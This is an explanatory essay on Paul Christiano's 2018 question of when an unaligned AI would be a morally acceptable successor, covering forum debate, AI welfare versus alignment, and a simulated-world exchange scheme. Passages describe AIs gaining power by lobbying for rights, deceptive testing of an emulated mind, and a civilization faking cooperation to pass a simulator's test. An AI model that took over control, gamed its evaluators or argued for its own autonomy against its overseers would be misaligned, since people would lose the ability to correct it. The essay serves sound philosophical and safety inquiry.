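# Paul Christiano's "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" and its reception

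## What Christiano asked, and his test for a good successor

"When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" is a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI. It is about a future in which AI systems decide what happens to the world and eventually to other stars and galaxies. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what humans want, often assume that any other kind of AI would use that power very badly. In an 80,000 Hours interview released in October 2018, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano described the opposite attitude, which he found reasonably common among machine learning researchers and academics, that a sophisticated AI may be an improvement on humans, much as humans are on bacteria, and that people should let it do its own thing. He thought neither side had reckoned with how hard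 the moral question is. Christiano asks in the essay how much value the future would lose if an AI that does not try to do what humans want took control of it, and whether humans could be content to hand the future to any such AI.

The essay drew a long comment thread on LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of the debate about AI risk. Several objections there depend on what Christiano meant by "aligned".

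### Alignment in the narrow sense

In April 2018 Christiano proposed to call an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. Suppose an AI goes to the store to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The AI is mistaken but still aligned, because it is trying to do what the operator wants. This is the *de dicto* reading of the definition, on which the AI pursues "what the operator wants", whatever it believes that to be. On the *de re* reading, the AI would have to pursue what the operator in fact wants, so an AI shopping for apples would not be aligned. Christiano granted that one could defend the *de re* reading, but he preferred the narrower *de dicto* one because the broader definition includes many other problems that he considered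 less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques.

An aligned AI can therefore misread an instruction, make a moral error, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano also conceded that the definition is very imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans do not generally aim at it, so one cannot infer an AI's motives just from the objective its developers trained it on. He thought "what the operator wants" was even harder to pin down.

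An unaligned AI, as the term is used here, is any AI that is not trying to do what its operators want, whether its own aims are dreadful, dull or excellent. A universe full of successful AI systems could therefore turn out well in two ways. The systems may be aligned and bring about what people want. Or they may flourish on their own terms, wanting things that people do not want for themselves, and people may on reflection be happy for them. Christiano spent most of his working time on the first possibility, but the essay is about the second. The question is whether people would approve of what the AI does with the universe, which is separate from whether the AI is a moral patient (a being whose welfare matters for its own sake).

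### The test as an inequality

Christiano needed a way to say when handing over the universe would be a reasonable thing to do, and he found it in a choice between two options. Humanity can give a particular AI control of the world, or it can accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. The AI is a good successor if he would rather give it control. He had in mind mostly what the AI would do with the rest of the universe and set aside what would happen to people on Earth. Writing V for the value of an outcome, the condition is

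V(successor) > 0.1 × V(extinction) + 0.9 × V(aligned AI).

Only ratios matter here, so we can set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a future with an aligned AI at 1. The right-hand side is then 0.9, so a good successor has to deliver more than nine tenths of the value an aligned AI would, which is a demanding standard. A competent aligned AI scores 1 and meets it trivially, because giving it the keys does not mean giving up control.

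Setting extinction at 0 assumes that nothing of value happens in the universe once humans are gone. One commenter questioned this. If morally valuable alien life could arise in the region that an AI from Earth would be able to reach, the commenter argued, then an expansionist AI with no moral value is much worse than humans blowing themselves up with nuclear weapons. Extinction leaves the space free for the aliens, and the AI takes it from them. In the arithmetic, 0 now stands for a universe in which nothing of value happens at all, and extinction is worth some amount e between 0 and 1. The bar becomes

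V(successor) > 0.9 + 0.1e.

If e is 0.5, the bar is 0.95, so an AI worth 0.92 would pass in an otherwise empty universe but fail in one where aliens would have made decent use of the space. The value of e changes the bar modestly because extinction has only a 10% weight in the gamble. It has a larger effect on how bad successors compare with extinction. A worthless AI that fills the reachable universe is as bad as extinction when e is 0, and worse by e otherwise. Subtracting e from both sides of the inequality gives V(successor) − e > 0.9(1 − e), a form of the test that holds on any scale. In this form, a good successor takes the world more than nine tenths of the way from extinction to an aligned future.

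### Is a good successor an aligned AI under another name?

A commenter on LessWrong argued that an unaligned AI is morally valuable exactly when it is in fact aligned, so one that scores above 0.9 by human lights must have been aligned all along. The commenter allowed that people can value pleasures and loves they do not share, but said few would value an AI whose goal was to suffer as much as possible, or one driven purely by hatred. On this view, anyone who calls an AI civilization worthwhile already assumes that its values agree with ours at some level, whether or not somebody deliberately designed that agreement.

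A second commenter had reacted the same way before noticing the narrow definition. The first commenter accepted that this cleared up the confusion, and added that we then care about *de re* alignment. On this view, moral worth depends on what the AI does, and its motives matter only as far as they predict its actions.

The objection is right that people apply the test using their own values, so any AI that passes must do things they approve of. But they can approve of what an AI does even if it doesn't take instructions from them, and the difference matters when they change their minds. If people discover after a century that they were wrong about what makes a life good, an aligned AI will try to follow the correction, because it was trying to do what they wanted, while a good successor will carry on with its own aims, which may or may not suit the new opinion. Another commenter gives the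 example of an attempt at alignment that almost works and produces an AI that runs on a fixed set of moral rules. Well-chosen rules could capture most of what humans value, though the AI would still be worse than one that lets people think further about what they want. If it followed its rules regardless of its operators' wishes, it would be unaligned in Christiano's sense, but it might still pass the test.

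A different commenter proposed that good successors share our *meta-preferences*, even if they do not share our preferences. The test is whether we could imagine wanting what they want if only non-essential facts about us were different. A taste for an unheard-of art form might pass easily. The commenter admitted to having no good answer to which facts are essential, and offered Christiano several possibilities. The essential facts might be very few, perhaps only whether the AI would take part in the world exchange, Christiano's thought experiment in which each civilization hands its world to a simulated one that would do the same. They might be many, such as a list of virtues that the AI embodies in a form very unlike ours. Or the framing might put too much weight on what a person can imagine, and there might be good successors whose wants no human could imagine having.

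The proposal explains how an AI could be strange and still deserve approval. It is incomplete as a test because the result depends almost entirely on which facts are listed as essential. A short list lets in almost anything, while a long enough one again requires something close to human values. In a June 2026 essay, the research group Forethought made a related point in more traditional terms. On many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what people would want if they were ideally reflective, so a future that looks alien now may still be consistent with human values. The difficulty is then to say what "ideally" means, a question philosophers have worked on for longer.

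### How much an unaligned AI might be worth

Christiano very reluctantly guessed that the second way recovers 25% of the expected value that humanity loses by building unaligned AI. He added that, after more thinking, his estimate could fall to 0% or rise above 90%.

On the scale used above, where extinction is worth 0, this makes the average unaligned AI worth about 0.25, far below the bar of 0.9. Some unaligned AIs could still be good successors, because 25% is an average and the test applies to one AI at a time. The average would be 0.25 if a quarter of the unaligned AIs that humans might build were worth 1 and the rest 0, in which case one in four would pass, or if every one were worth 0.25, in which case none would. If no AI scores below 0, an average of 0.25 allows at most 0.25/0.9 of them, or about 28%, to reach the bar.

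Some of the spread in Christiano's estimate must also come from doubt about morality itself, since he expected thinking, and not only engineering, to change the estimate. For example, all unaligned AIs might be alike, with a one in four chance that they are all as good as an aligned AI and a three in four chance that they are all worth nothing. Then no AI would pass his test today, because each would have an expected value of 0.25, but once the moral question was answered, either all of them would pass or none would. The estimate is a reason to study the question under either reading, to learn how to pick a good AI if they differ, or whether any are good if they are alike.

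In the October 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano said he was not excited by an AI half as good as "humans doing their thing", since that is still half as bad as extinction. Preventing it would be half as important as preventing extinction, and he thought a factor of two would not decide what anyone should work on. By the same reasoning, the 25% guess makes the average unaligned AI three quarters as bad as extinction. This is why the essay sets its bar so high. He was interested in whether some unaligned AI could come close to the best outcome. He agreed that most would not, but he thought that some very inhuman ones would.

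Three years later he sounded no more hopeful about the bad cases. In an interview with Filan (2021), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, after accounting for the chance that the failure never happens. If humanity were certain to fail at alignment as badly as possible, he said, the loss would be close to 100%, though the result would probably not be literally as bad as a barren earth. This is compatible with the 25% figure, which is an average over unaligned AI rather than an estimate for the worst failures. Still, someone who expected most failures to be of the worst kind would have to put the average value well below 25%.

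One LessWrong commenter disagreed about where the paperclip maximizer belongs on the scale. It is the stock example of a worthless AI, and its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Christiano describes optimists who agree that handing the universe to such a machine would be a problem but do not find it realistic. The commenter rejected that description, writing that paperclip maximizers are realistic enough but "they are not really that bad". The commenter argued that human civilization would at least have left a permanent mark on the universe, and that our descendants in a million years will not share our values anyway and may well have values that look as ridiculous to us as making paperclips.

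Another participant found this hard to comprehend and answered with an analogy. A caveman shown the modern world would see people without caves, campfires or hunting and conclude that they had lost everything, although they have better shelter and plenty of food. The participant argued that means change beyond recognition while ends such as love, beauty and happiness persist, and that a maximizer pursues none of these ends. The first commenter replied that the gap between us and a caveman is tiny compared with the gap between us and minds that have been genetically engineered or uploaded into computers. The commenter cared less about the maximizer's flourishing than about that of such descendants, but "not by much".

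Christiano answered that the disagreement is mostly about quantity. If a universe of paperclips is 50% of the way from extinction to flourishing, then it is nearly as bad as extinction, and avoiding it is nearly as important. The commenter countered that if it is 99% of the way, it is pretty good. Both statements are consistent with the test, since a maximizer would fail it at 50% and pass it at 99%, so the dispute is over which number is right. The argument from drifting values gives little support to 99%. It shows at most that an ordinary human future might be worth less to us than we hope, and people who still have an aligned AI working for them can try to do something about the drift. The number could also be negative. A third participant warned that a maximizer might be much worse than extinction by nuclear war if its internal processes could suffer, a possibility that neither side's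 scale from extinction to flourishing includes.

### Why alignment stays plan A

Christiano wrote that even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, they should strongly prefer to build an aligned one. His reason is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Handing the universe to an unaligned AI is more or less irreversible, while building an aligned AI leaves every option available, including handing over to the unaligned one later.

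Christiano can consistently prefer alignment even to a good successor, because his test compares the successor with a risky attempt at alignment, while the preference compares it with a successful one. Suppose an unaligned AI has a 95% chance of being worth 1 and a 5% chance of being worth 0. Its expected value is 0.95, so it is a good successor. People with an aligned AI could take their time, find out which it is, and hand over only in the good case. That would secure the full 1, so waiting is worth 0.05.

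Room to reflect mattered to Christiano because he saw no sign that humans would have, before AI arrives, satisfactory answers about what kind of life they want to exist. He denied that this is parochial, since both sides can want a universe eventually full of morally valuable AI and disagree only about whether to hand over to whatever people can build today. He also said the topic scared him a little, because people might take it as an excuse for optimism they cannot back up.

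The argument assumes that people with an aligned AI would reflect well, which the narrow definition doesn't guarantee. In the comments on that definition, Wei Dai, a frequent participant on LessWrong, pointed out that an AI that sincerely tries to help can still corrupt its users' values. It may give them power faster than their moral development can keep up, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Christiano told Filan about a similar fear, that a society that has gone down a bad path will be content with where it is, and nobody outside it will be there to say that it should try again. If so, an aligned future is also a gamble, and the option is worth less than the small calculation suggests.

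A good successor could still serve as a plan B if alignment proves very hard. The 10% in Christiano's definition is a stipulation and can be replaced with any probability p of extinction. With extinction valued at 0, the bar is then 1 − p. If the attempt at alignment carries a 50% risk of extinction, an unaligned AI worth 0.6 is the better choice, although it falls far short of the 0.9 required by the original definition. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that a clear account of which unaligned AIs are good would let things turn out all right even if people mess up alignment. He noted that the problem had received very little effort, even compared with alignment, and might prove much easier or much harder. He called it his best guess for the highest-impact question in moral philosophy. When a reader was surprised that he gave high priority to any work in moral philosophy, he answered that this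 made it easier for any particular question to top the list.

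## Why an AI that deserves care may still be a bad ruler

Christiano's essay separates two properties an AI might have. It might be a moral patient, for instance because it can suffer, and it might have preferences that we think it is morally good to satisfy. Christiano thought the two properties might be related, but only in a complex and subtle way, and he worried that compassionate people would confuse them. Someone who argues that we should care about an AI's welfare can easily end up also arguing that we should be happy with whatever the AI chooses to do.

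An AI could deserve care, be a good ruler, both, or neither. A digital copy of a kind and curious person can suffer and would probably use power well. A conscious AI that wants only paperclips, and is miserable whenever somebody stops it from making them, deserves care but would be a terrible ruler. An AI with no experiences can't be hurt, but it might have good preferences, such as wanting to fill the galaxies with happy and varied civilizations. An unconscious paperclip maker neither deserves care nor would rule well.

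In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Robert Wiblin, used pigs as an example of beings that deserve care but should not rule. He thought people should make pigs' lives good, but he would not give pigs a share of GDP to organize as they would like. He added that the comparison is imperfect, because we think our values are better than those of pigs, and it is less clear that our values are better than those of an AI.

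### Why preferences matter more in the long run

An AI that controls the universe's resources decides how nearly all of them are used. Its own experiences will be a small part of what exists unless it fills the universe with copies of itself, and that too would result from its preferences. One commenter on LessWrong thought the most useful work would be on consciousness, to help people estimate how much experience different futures would contain and whether it would be good or bad. Christiano answered that the preferences of the AI we build seem far more important than its experience.

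Christiano also doubted that a good future could come about as a side effect. Suppose an AI wants to make many objects of a certain kind, and these objects turn out to have valuable experiences. He thought the total amount of valuable experience would probably still be too small to matter morally, because no one would be optimizing for it. A poultry farm, for example, may hold thousands of conscious animals, but the farmer breeds and houses them for cheap meat, and their lives are far worse than the same land and feed could support. If an AI's by-products yield a thousandth of the value per star that a deliberate effort would, its universe scores 0.001 on the scale where an aligned future is worth 1, however many conscious beings live in it.

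The commenter replied that the future might contain artificial life with messy, inconsistent preferences and valuable experiences, rather than belong to a hyper-rational AI with well-defined preferences. Social or evolutionary forces might shape that future more than any single agent does. Such a world would have no ruler whose preferences we could examine, so its inhabitants' experiences would be a more direct guide to its value. But evolution and competition do not select for good experiences either, so Christiano's reason for expecting them to be scarce still partly applies.

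Another commenter, whose ethics put most weight on suffering, would accept an unaligned AI as long as it did not create a lot more suffering. Fearing that it might, the commenter quoted a paper they had co-written, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017). Pain or something like it occurs in a wide variety of animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to guide behavior. A superintelligence that builds worker robots or software agents might therefore make them able to feel pain, if that is the most efficient way to control them. Humans also evolved empathy for one another, but an AI without rivals may have no comparable reason to care about its workers, so it could create vast populations that sometimes suffer. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI is likely to run a great many of them, but there may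 be far fewer sufferers if suffering requires a specific kind of self-model.

Pleasure might be as useful as pain for steering a worker, so this argument does not establish that bad experiences would outweigh good ones. But it does show that a universe where nobody optimizes for good experiences need not be neutral. The future worth 0.001 in the example above would be worse than extinction if it also contained accidental suffering that slightly outweighed that value.

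An aligned AI could cause the same harm. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that people programmed to care only about humans, and that is indifferent to the suffering of its own subprocesses. But the operators of an aligned AI could at least find out about the suffering and tell the AI to stop causing it.

In all these cases, the ruling AI's preferences determine how the other AIs fare, so even someone who cared only about AI welfare would have reason to ask what those preferences are. According to a comment on *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, has argued that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare.

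### Children and corporations

Christiano thought that optimists who find a paperclip maximizer unrealistic are comparing AI to the children we raise. They imagine our automated children spreading through the universe and making their own strange equivalent of art. He replied that it would be just as accurate to compare AI to the corporations we create, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading instead and maximizing its own strange equivalent of profit.

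In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano gave the optimists a better argument. An agent that wants only paperclips is so odd that someone might have to build it deliberately. Evolution produced humans through blind optimization, and machine learning is also a kind of blind optimization, so perhaps it will produce something good too. We would also have been unhappy if our ancestors had tried to impose their values on the whole future. Wiblin objected that humans from 500 years ago were built much as we are, while an AI might have a completely different design. Christiano also found the analogy with descendants unpersuasive as it stood.

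Parents can trust a child with the future largely because the child has a brain like theirs and grows up among people. An AI is more like a company, because developers build it to do useful work. But the people in a company such as PepsiCo are the part of it most likely to have decent values, and full automation would remove them.

Christiano thought neither analogy was remotely accurate. He granted that PepsiCo maximizing profit might be morally valuable in itself, and that people might never build an AI like a corporation, though he found neither obvious. The comparison therefore shows only that the optimistic default is unproved. It does not show how likely an unaligned AI is to resemble PepsiCo, or that a universe controlled by such an AI would be worthless. Matthew Barnett, who quotes Christiano on this point in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), suspects that the pessimists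 rely on a stereotype too.

### The risk of too much sympathy

Christiano expected developers would soon be able to optimize AI systems to be sympathetic. He argued that if people sympathize with whatever AI can look sympathetic, they can no longer steer towards the kind that deserves their sympathy. He imagined an AI with the aims of PepsiCo that is much better than humans at seeming human, in a world where anyone who doubts it looks like a moral monster.

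In the interview, Christiano described how such an AI might come to hold power. When he talked about automated corporations that own resources and use them for no human purpose, people often called this absurd, because a machine has no legal right to own things and humans would simply take its property. Christiano thought they probably wouldn't, because the AIs would make compelling appeals for their rights, and a society that seized their property anyway would look terrible. He said that ordinary corporations already have enough rights for the danger to arise, but that AIs, unlike those corporations, could plead as a person can and would be the most effective lobbyists in the debate.

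Wiblin had assumed that people would confiscate the property by default. People are still cruel to animals even though many believe animals can suffer, which seems to support him. Christiano answered that such cases usually involve a large imbalance of power, whereas here the AIs would be powerful and eloquent advocates for themselves. He also suspected that most people link moral concern to liberty and self-determination more tightly than Wiblin does, and that public debate would therefore collapse into being for or against AIs. He was not confident about any of it: "These are not like 80% views. These are 40% views." He also considered the issue less important than the details of how to make alignment work.

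Christiano said that he cared about the welfare of AIs and thought they would probably be moral patients at some point. He saw no contradiction between this and believing that it would be a terrible moral error to create such beings or give them more authority over the world.

The 2025 essay *AI welfare vs. AI rights* similarly distinguishes between protecting AIs from harm, much as child welfare laws protect children, and granting them legal autonomy and freedoms. If an AI is a moral patient, that is a strong reason to protect it. Autonomy would also let the AI act on its preferences, so the decision to grant autonomy should also depend on what the AI wants.

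### The risk of too little sympathy

Christiano's essay acknowledged the reverse risk, that humans can be terrible to creatures that deserve sympathy. He proposed thinking about the nature of the AIs we build, and acting with compassion while we are uncertain whether they suffer and whether their suffering matters. The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that this approach will be very hard to combine with alignment, because the usual ways of making an AI safe would be grave wrongs if done to a person.

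Their main example is Emma, an emulation of a human brain that a fictional company creates from scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests her in virtual worlds, often letting her believe she has escaped into the real one. When she makes an undesirable choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. It makes her feel stress or fear when she has unaligned thoughts, until she stops having them, and it deletes many copies of her. The company allows limited use only after about 10 million subjective years, which take just under two years of real time, and testing then continues for another 10 billion subjective years.

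Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this story: wrongful creation, destruction, infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Some of them are hard to separate from safety. To learn how Emma would behave if she were free, for example, the company has to deceive her into believing that she is.

The company might try to make up for the harm by giving Emma a great deal of pleasure. Bradley and Saad answer that such benefits do not erase a wrong, and that a pleasant life for a later copy does nothing for the copies the company has deleted. The company might instead make Emma want to serve. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious instrument whose makers gave it a deep desire to dive into the Sun and collect data. They argue that even if creating such a being were acceptable, nobody can write Emma's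 values into her from the start, and the company commits many of the wrongs during the long training that shapes them. Christiano had told 80,000 Hours that agents whose preferences fit with those of existing agents would cause less conflict and suffering than agents who want very different things. That may be true of the finished AI, but it doesn't excuse how developers produce it.

Doubt about whether an AI is a moral patient only partly weakens the objection. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to give less than a 1% probability to Emma's having interests comparable to an ordinary human's. At 1%, the 10 billion years of later testing are equivalent in expectation to 100 million years of testing a being that certainly has those interests. They extend the argument to advanced successors of current deep learning systems. The evidence of moral patienthood is weaker there, but they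 argue that in some cases it is still strong enough to demand moral consideration.

They also see strong moral reason to align any highly capable system that people create, so their paper is not a case for unaligned AI. They suggest a global moratorium on systems more advanced than today's until there is a plan for both problems. If that is unrealistic, they suggest measures such as targeted bans, taxes on mistreatment and legal protection. They also note that appearances can mislead in both directions. Emma's makers have an incentive to prevent her from appearing to suffer, whether or not she does. Legal protection could give AIs that are not moral patients a reason to look as if they are, which is close to what Christiano fears.

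Christiano's test for a good successor leaves out these harms. It compares what different AIs would do with the universe and deducts nothing for how developers treated an aligned AI while they built it. The deduction might be tiny compared with the value of all the galaxies, but Bradley and Saad would not treat that as decisive. They are suspicious of any claim that harming outsiders serves a greater good, because people have often defended atrocities this way.

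### Christiano's position in 2023

Five years after the essay, Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, discussed the same questions with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023). His view on handing over control had not changed. He did not want to give the world to some random AI shaped by web text and by what was good for making money. He doubted that he would be happy, even in a hundred years, to discard humans and start over with machines. He said that most of the goodness of humans comes from the option value of getting to think for a long time.

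Christiano put more stress on mistreatment than he had in 2018. He thought there was a significant chance that people would eventually build AIs whose mistreatment would matter a great deal, and he was too uncertain to rule this out even for the systems of 2023. He told Patel that if developers think they may be committing a moral atrocity, "plan A is to stop building such AI systems" until they understand what they are doing. He particularly disliked a middle course in which companies acknowledge that their AIs may be persons but still build vast numbers of them for profit.

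This adds a condition to the essay's preference for aligned AI. Christiano now thought the best path was to build cognitive tools that help people, as a calculator does, but are not moral patients. Building such tools would remove the conflict that Bradley and Saad describe, since the tools would have no interests to harm. Bradley and Saad call this the most obvious way out, but warn that it may be unrealistic.

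Patel suggested that the control that alignment researchers want over AIs would be worse than totalitarian if anyone exercised it over humans. Christiano answered that research into whether an AI resents its situation is probably good for both sides, because it would mainly lead people to avoid building such an AI. He was less sure about research on safely using AIs that would murder humans if they could. He saw it as a sensible backup in case developers were wrong about what they had built, but he thought developers who expected their systems to want to rebel should mostly not build them. He thought that if most humans wanted machines to replace them, that would be a legitimate but complicated position, and he would not want to be the person who initiated the replacement.

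## The golden rule and the exchange of simulated worlds

Christiano often met people in AI alignment who believed that no unaligned AI would be a good successor, and he set out to show that at least one would be. He began with the golden rule, the idea that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us if we changed places. He had already written about it in a blog post, *The golden rule* (Christiano, 2014).

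### Aliens and the veil of ignorance

Christiano wants to relieve the suffering of people in extreme poverty and animals on factory farms, even though they can offer little in return, largely because he would want them to do the same for him. He has similar intuitions about aliens. He would hesitate to let the people of Earth harm the people of Alpha Centauri, for many of the same reasons that he would object to one country harming another.

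Christiano argued that if alignment is difficult, humans may be in much the same position with an unaligned AI. Humans have all the power because they got here first. But if they use it to prevent any unaligned AI from existing, they may run a large risk of going extinct or of building an AI that nobody would be happy with. A "good cosmic citizen" might prefer to hand control to an utterly alien AI.

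Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same distribution as humans. Suppose evolution could have produced many different civilizations on planets like Earth, some more likely than others. Humanity is one random draw from these possibilities, and a perfect simulation of such a planet, with evolution starting from the beginning, would be another.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano supported the intuition with the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. Behind the veil, you are as likely to have the simulated species' values as human values. Suppose humans would succeed with their own AI 90% of the time, while the simulated species would certainly make good use of the world. You then get what you want with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if humans keep control, and 0.5 if they hand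 it over.

Someone who already knows that they are human can object that human values get 0.9 in the first case and perhaps nothing in the second. Christiano acknowledged that the other species might be much worse by our values. Wiblin asked why someone who thinks there are no moral facts, and who simply wants what they want, should care about other runs of evolution. Someone who believes in objective moral facts has less reason to object, since another species might discover those facts as well as we did. Wiblin thought humans had perhaps done better than average, but that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they had succeeded where almost every other species would fail. Christiano added that early moral errors may matter little if a species is on the right path of deliberation.

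For the person who cares only about their own values, he needed an arrangement in which those values also gain.

### How the exchange works

Christiano asked readers to imagine a civilization that builds its successor by simulating a planet like Earth. The simulators wait, restarting the simulation if necessary, until intelligent life evolves and forms a civilization. When that civilization is almost as mature as their own, they show it the real world and hand over control.

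One reader asked how a less mature civilization could be more powerful. Christiano answered that its members run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than the people outside, and could quickly overtake them once released. Ecological disaster would not threaten them in the same way. They would also face an easier alignment problem, because they would not think much more slowly than any AI they built. He compared them to humans who had learned to upload their brains efficiently.

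If every civilization did this, each would give up its own world and get one inside another civilization's simulation. Each set of values would control as many worlds as before, but in different places. Christiano thought this much better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction. Another commenter saw no point in this, since a successful simulation would only double the population, which people could do by uploading minds and having more children. But the released civilization takes over the outside world, and it can do for itself what its hosts would have needed an aligned AI to do.

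Some civilizations would accept a new world without giving up their old one. To exclude them, Christiano proposes that the simulators first test whether a civilization would hand its world to simulated aliens rather than risk extinction, and release the civilization only if it would.

Suppose there are 100 civilizations, 50 willing to exchange and 50 not. A civilization that acts alone succeeds 90% of the time, and a released civilization always succeeds. The table shows how many worlds each group's values end up controlling.

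| | Willing group | Unwilling group | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody exchanges | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Willing civilizations hand over without a test | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| Willing civilizations test first | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Without a test, half of the 50 worlds that the willing group gives away go to unwilling civilizations. The total number of worlds saved is the same as with a test, so someone who doesn't mind who inherits them might accept this. Christiano noted that this would be acceptable under some moral views but not under many others. For the willing group, exchanging without a test is better than not exchanging only if more than 90% of all civilizations are willing. With a reliable test, the group gains from the exchange no matter how small it is.

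Christiano thought the share of willing civilizations mattered mainly because it determines how many times the simulators have to try, which is ten on average if only 10% are willing. But the share matters more if the test makes mistakes. In the example, the willing group loses its advantage once a tenth of the released civilizations are unwilling, which happens when the test passes one unwilling civilization in nine. If only 10% of civilizations are willing, the advantage is lost when the test passes about one unwilling civilization in eighty.

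The example also assumes a universe large enough that civilizations with values like ours appear in other people's simulations. It leaves out the civilizations that fail the test. Creating and confining them raises the same objections that Bradley and Saad make to the treatment of Emma. Christiano did consider whether people would dislike moving into an alien simulation so much that the exchange would itself be a moral catastrophe, but he was skeptical.

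### Why an updateless agent would take part

A civilization outside the simulation that agrees to the exchange gives its world to strangers, and its actions don't cause anyone elsewhere to release a civilization with its values. Christiano thought the exchange still makes sense under updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned its situation.

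Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) illustrates updatelessness with a coin toss. A perfect predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Once you have seen tails, paying only costs you $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing tails.

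For a civilization, learning that it is on the outside is like seeing the coin land tails. Before a willing civilization learns where it is, a policy of exchanging gives its values one world for each world it gives up, while acting alone gives them 0.9. This result holds only if other willing civilizations reason similarly, so that its choice is evidence about theirs.

Philosophers and alignment researchers call such cooperation acausal, because the parties help one another without causal contact. Oesterheld illustrates it with a game for 20 people who think alike and cannot communicate. Each can either cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect and take $5. Whatever the others do, a player earns $5 more by defecting. But everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and only $5 if all defect. A player who expects similar people to reach the same conclusion has reason to cooperate.

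Oesterheld applies this to a universe large enough to contain many distant civilizations, some of which reason as we do. An agent who cares mainly about reducing suffering might also promote art or knowledge when doing so takes few resources, since this makes it more likely that art lovers elsewhere reduce suffering. The agents who receive help need not be the ones who return it. In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, a post announcing the paper, Oesterheld adds that agents don't need to check whether others helped, as long as they know in advance that the others reason similarly. In Christiano's scheme, by contrast, the simulators must examine a particular civilization before they release it. The essay *Acausal normalcy* also disputes the common view that acausal trade depends on civilizations simulating one another.

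According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*, researchers now call Oesterheld's idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The center lists work on it up to 2025 but does not count it among its current research priorities.

### Why a selfish causal agent might take part

Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act with the best effects and ignore what the act reveals about distant strangers. Oesterheld notes that a causal agent might commit to cooperating with copies of itself made later, since it can still affect them. It has no such reason to cooperate with civilizations that already exist elsewhere.

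Christiano gave a different reason for an agent that uses causal decision theory to run the scheme. The agent can't tell whether it is outside, deciding whether to create aliens, or inside a simulation where someone else is testing it for kindness. If it is inside, running the scheme causes its own release.

Let p be the probability that we are inside. Suppose that release is worth 1 to us, going it alone on the outside is worth 0.9, and a world run by our alien successors is worth nothing to us. Suppose also that simulators give nothing to a civilization that fails. If we run the scheme, we get 1 when we are inside and 0 when we are outside, so its expected value is p. If we refuse, we get 0 inside and 0.9 outside, which makes 0.9(1 − p). Cooperating pays when

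p > 0.9(1 − p), that is, when p > 0.9/1.9, or about 47%.

We can roughly estimate p by counting civilizations. Suppose there are N civilizations outside the simulations, a fraction f of them run the scheme, and each of those needs 1/f simulations on average to find a willing successor. Together they simulate fN × 1/f = N civilizations, so there are as many civilizations inside as outside, whatever f is. If we are equally likely to be any of them, p is 50%, just above the threshold. Cooperating is then worth 0.5 and refusing 0.45, the same ratio as the 50 and 45 worlds in the table.

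The margin is small, so the resources needed to run the simulations could cancel it even if they were modest. Christiano suggested the simulations might need a lot of resources, but he also thought simulators could use fewer by testing individuals and small groups instead of whole civilizations. If people in these partial simulations cannot tell that anyone is testing them, they may greatly outnumber the people outside, which would raise p.

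The biggest assumption is that nobody can fool the test. A selfish causal agent would prefer to appear willing to give up its world, then get out if it is inside a simulation and keep its world if it is not. That strategy would be worth p + 0.9(1 − p), or 0.95 when p is 50%, far more than honest cooperation. Christiano acknowledged that the argument depends on how accurately the simulators can judge intentions, and on whether a civilization can look nice and then defect.

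A similar argument applies to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second, smaller prize behind. Oesterheld observes that a causal agent may leave the smaller prize if it thinks it could be the predictor's simulation, provided the simulated agent cares about money paid to the real one. Christiano's scheme doesn't need that condition, because the simulated civilization itself receives the prize.

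### Could anyone carry out the test?

The longest technical exchange on LessWrong was about what the simulators have to find out about a civilization before releasing it. One commenter pointed out that they need a civilization that tests its own successors, who must in turn test theirs, and so on. Generosity is not enough, because releasing a civilization that would hand its world to anyone amounts to releasing a random one. The commenter saw a hint of a solution in logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. But it learns very slowly in this setting, and it is not a full decision theory.

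Christiano did not think the test needed to be complicated. He suggested that you could release the civilization with a probability equal to your estimate that it would follow this same rule. If the aliens came up with a cleverer plan, you could judge it when you saw it. The commenter replied that making a self-referential rule precise would still take some work, though it didn't seem impossible. Christiano conceded that he could not define the rule formally, but he thought an observer could recognize aliens running the scheme, much as one could recognize someone building an AI.

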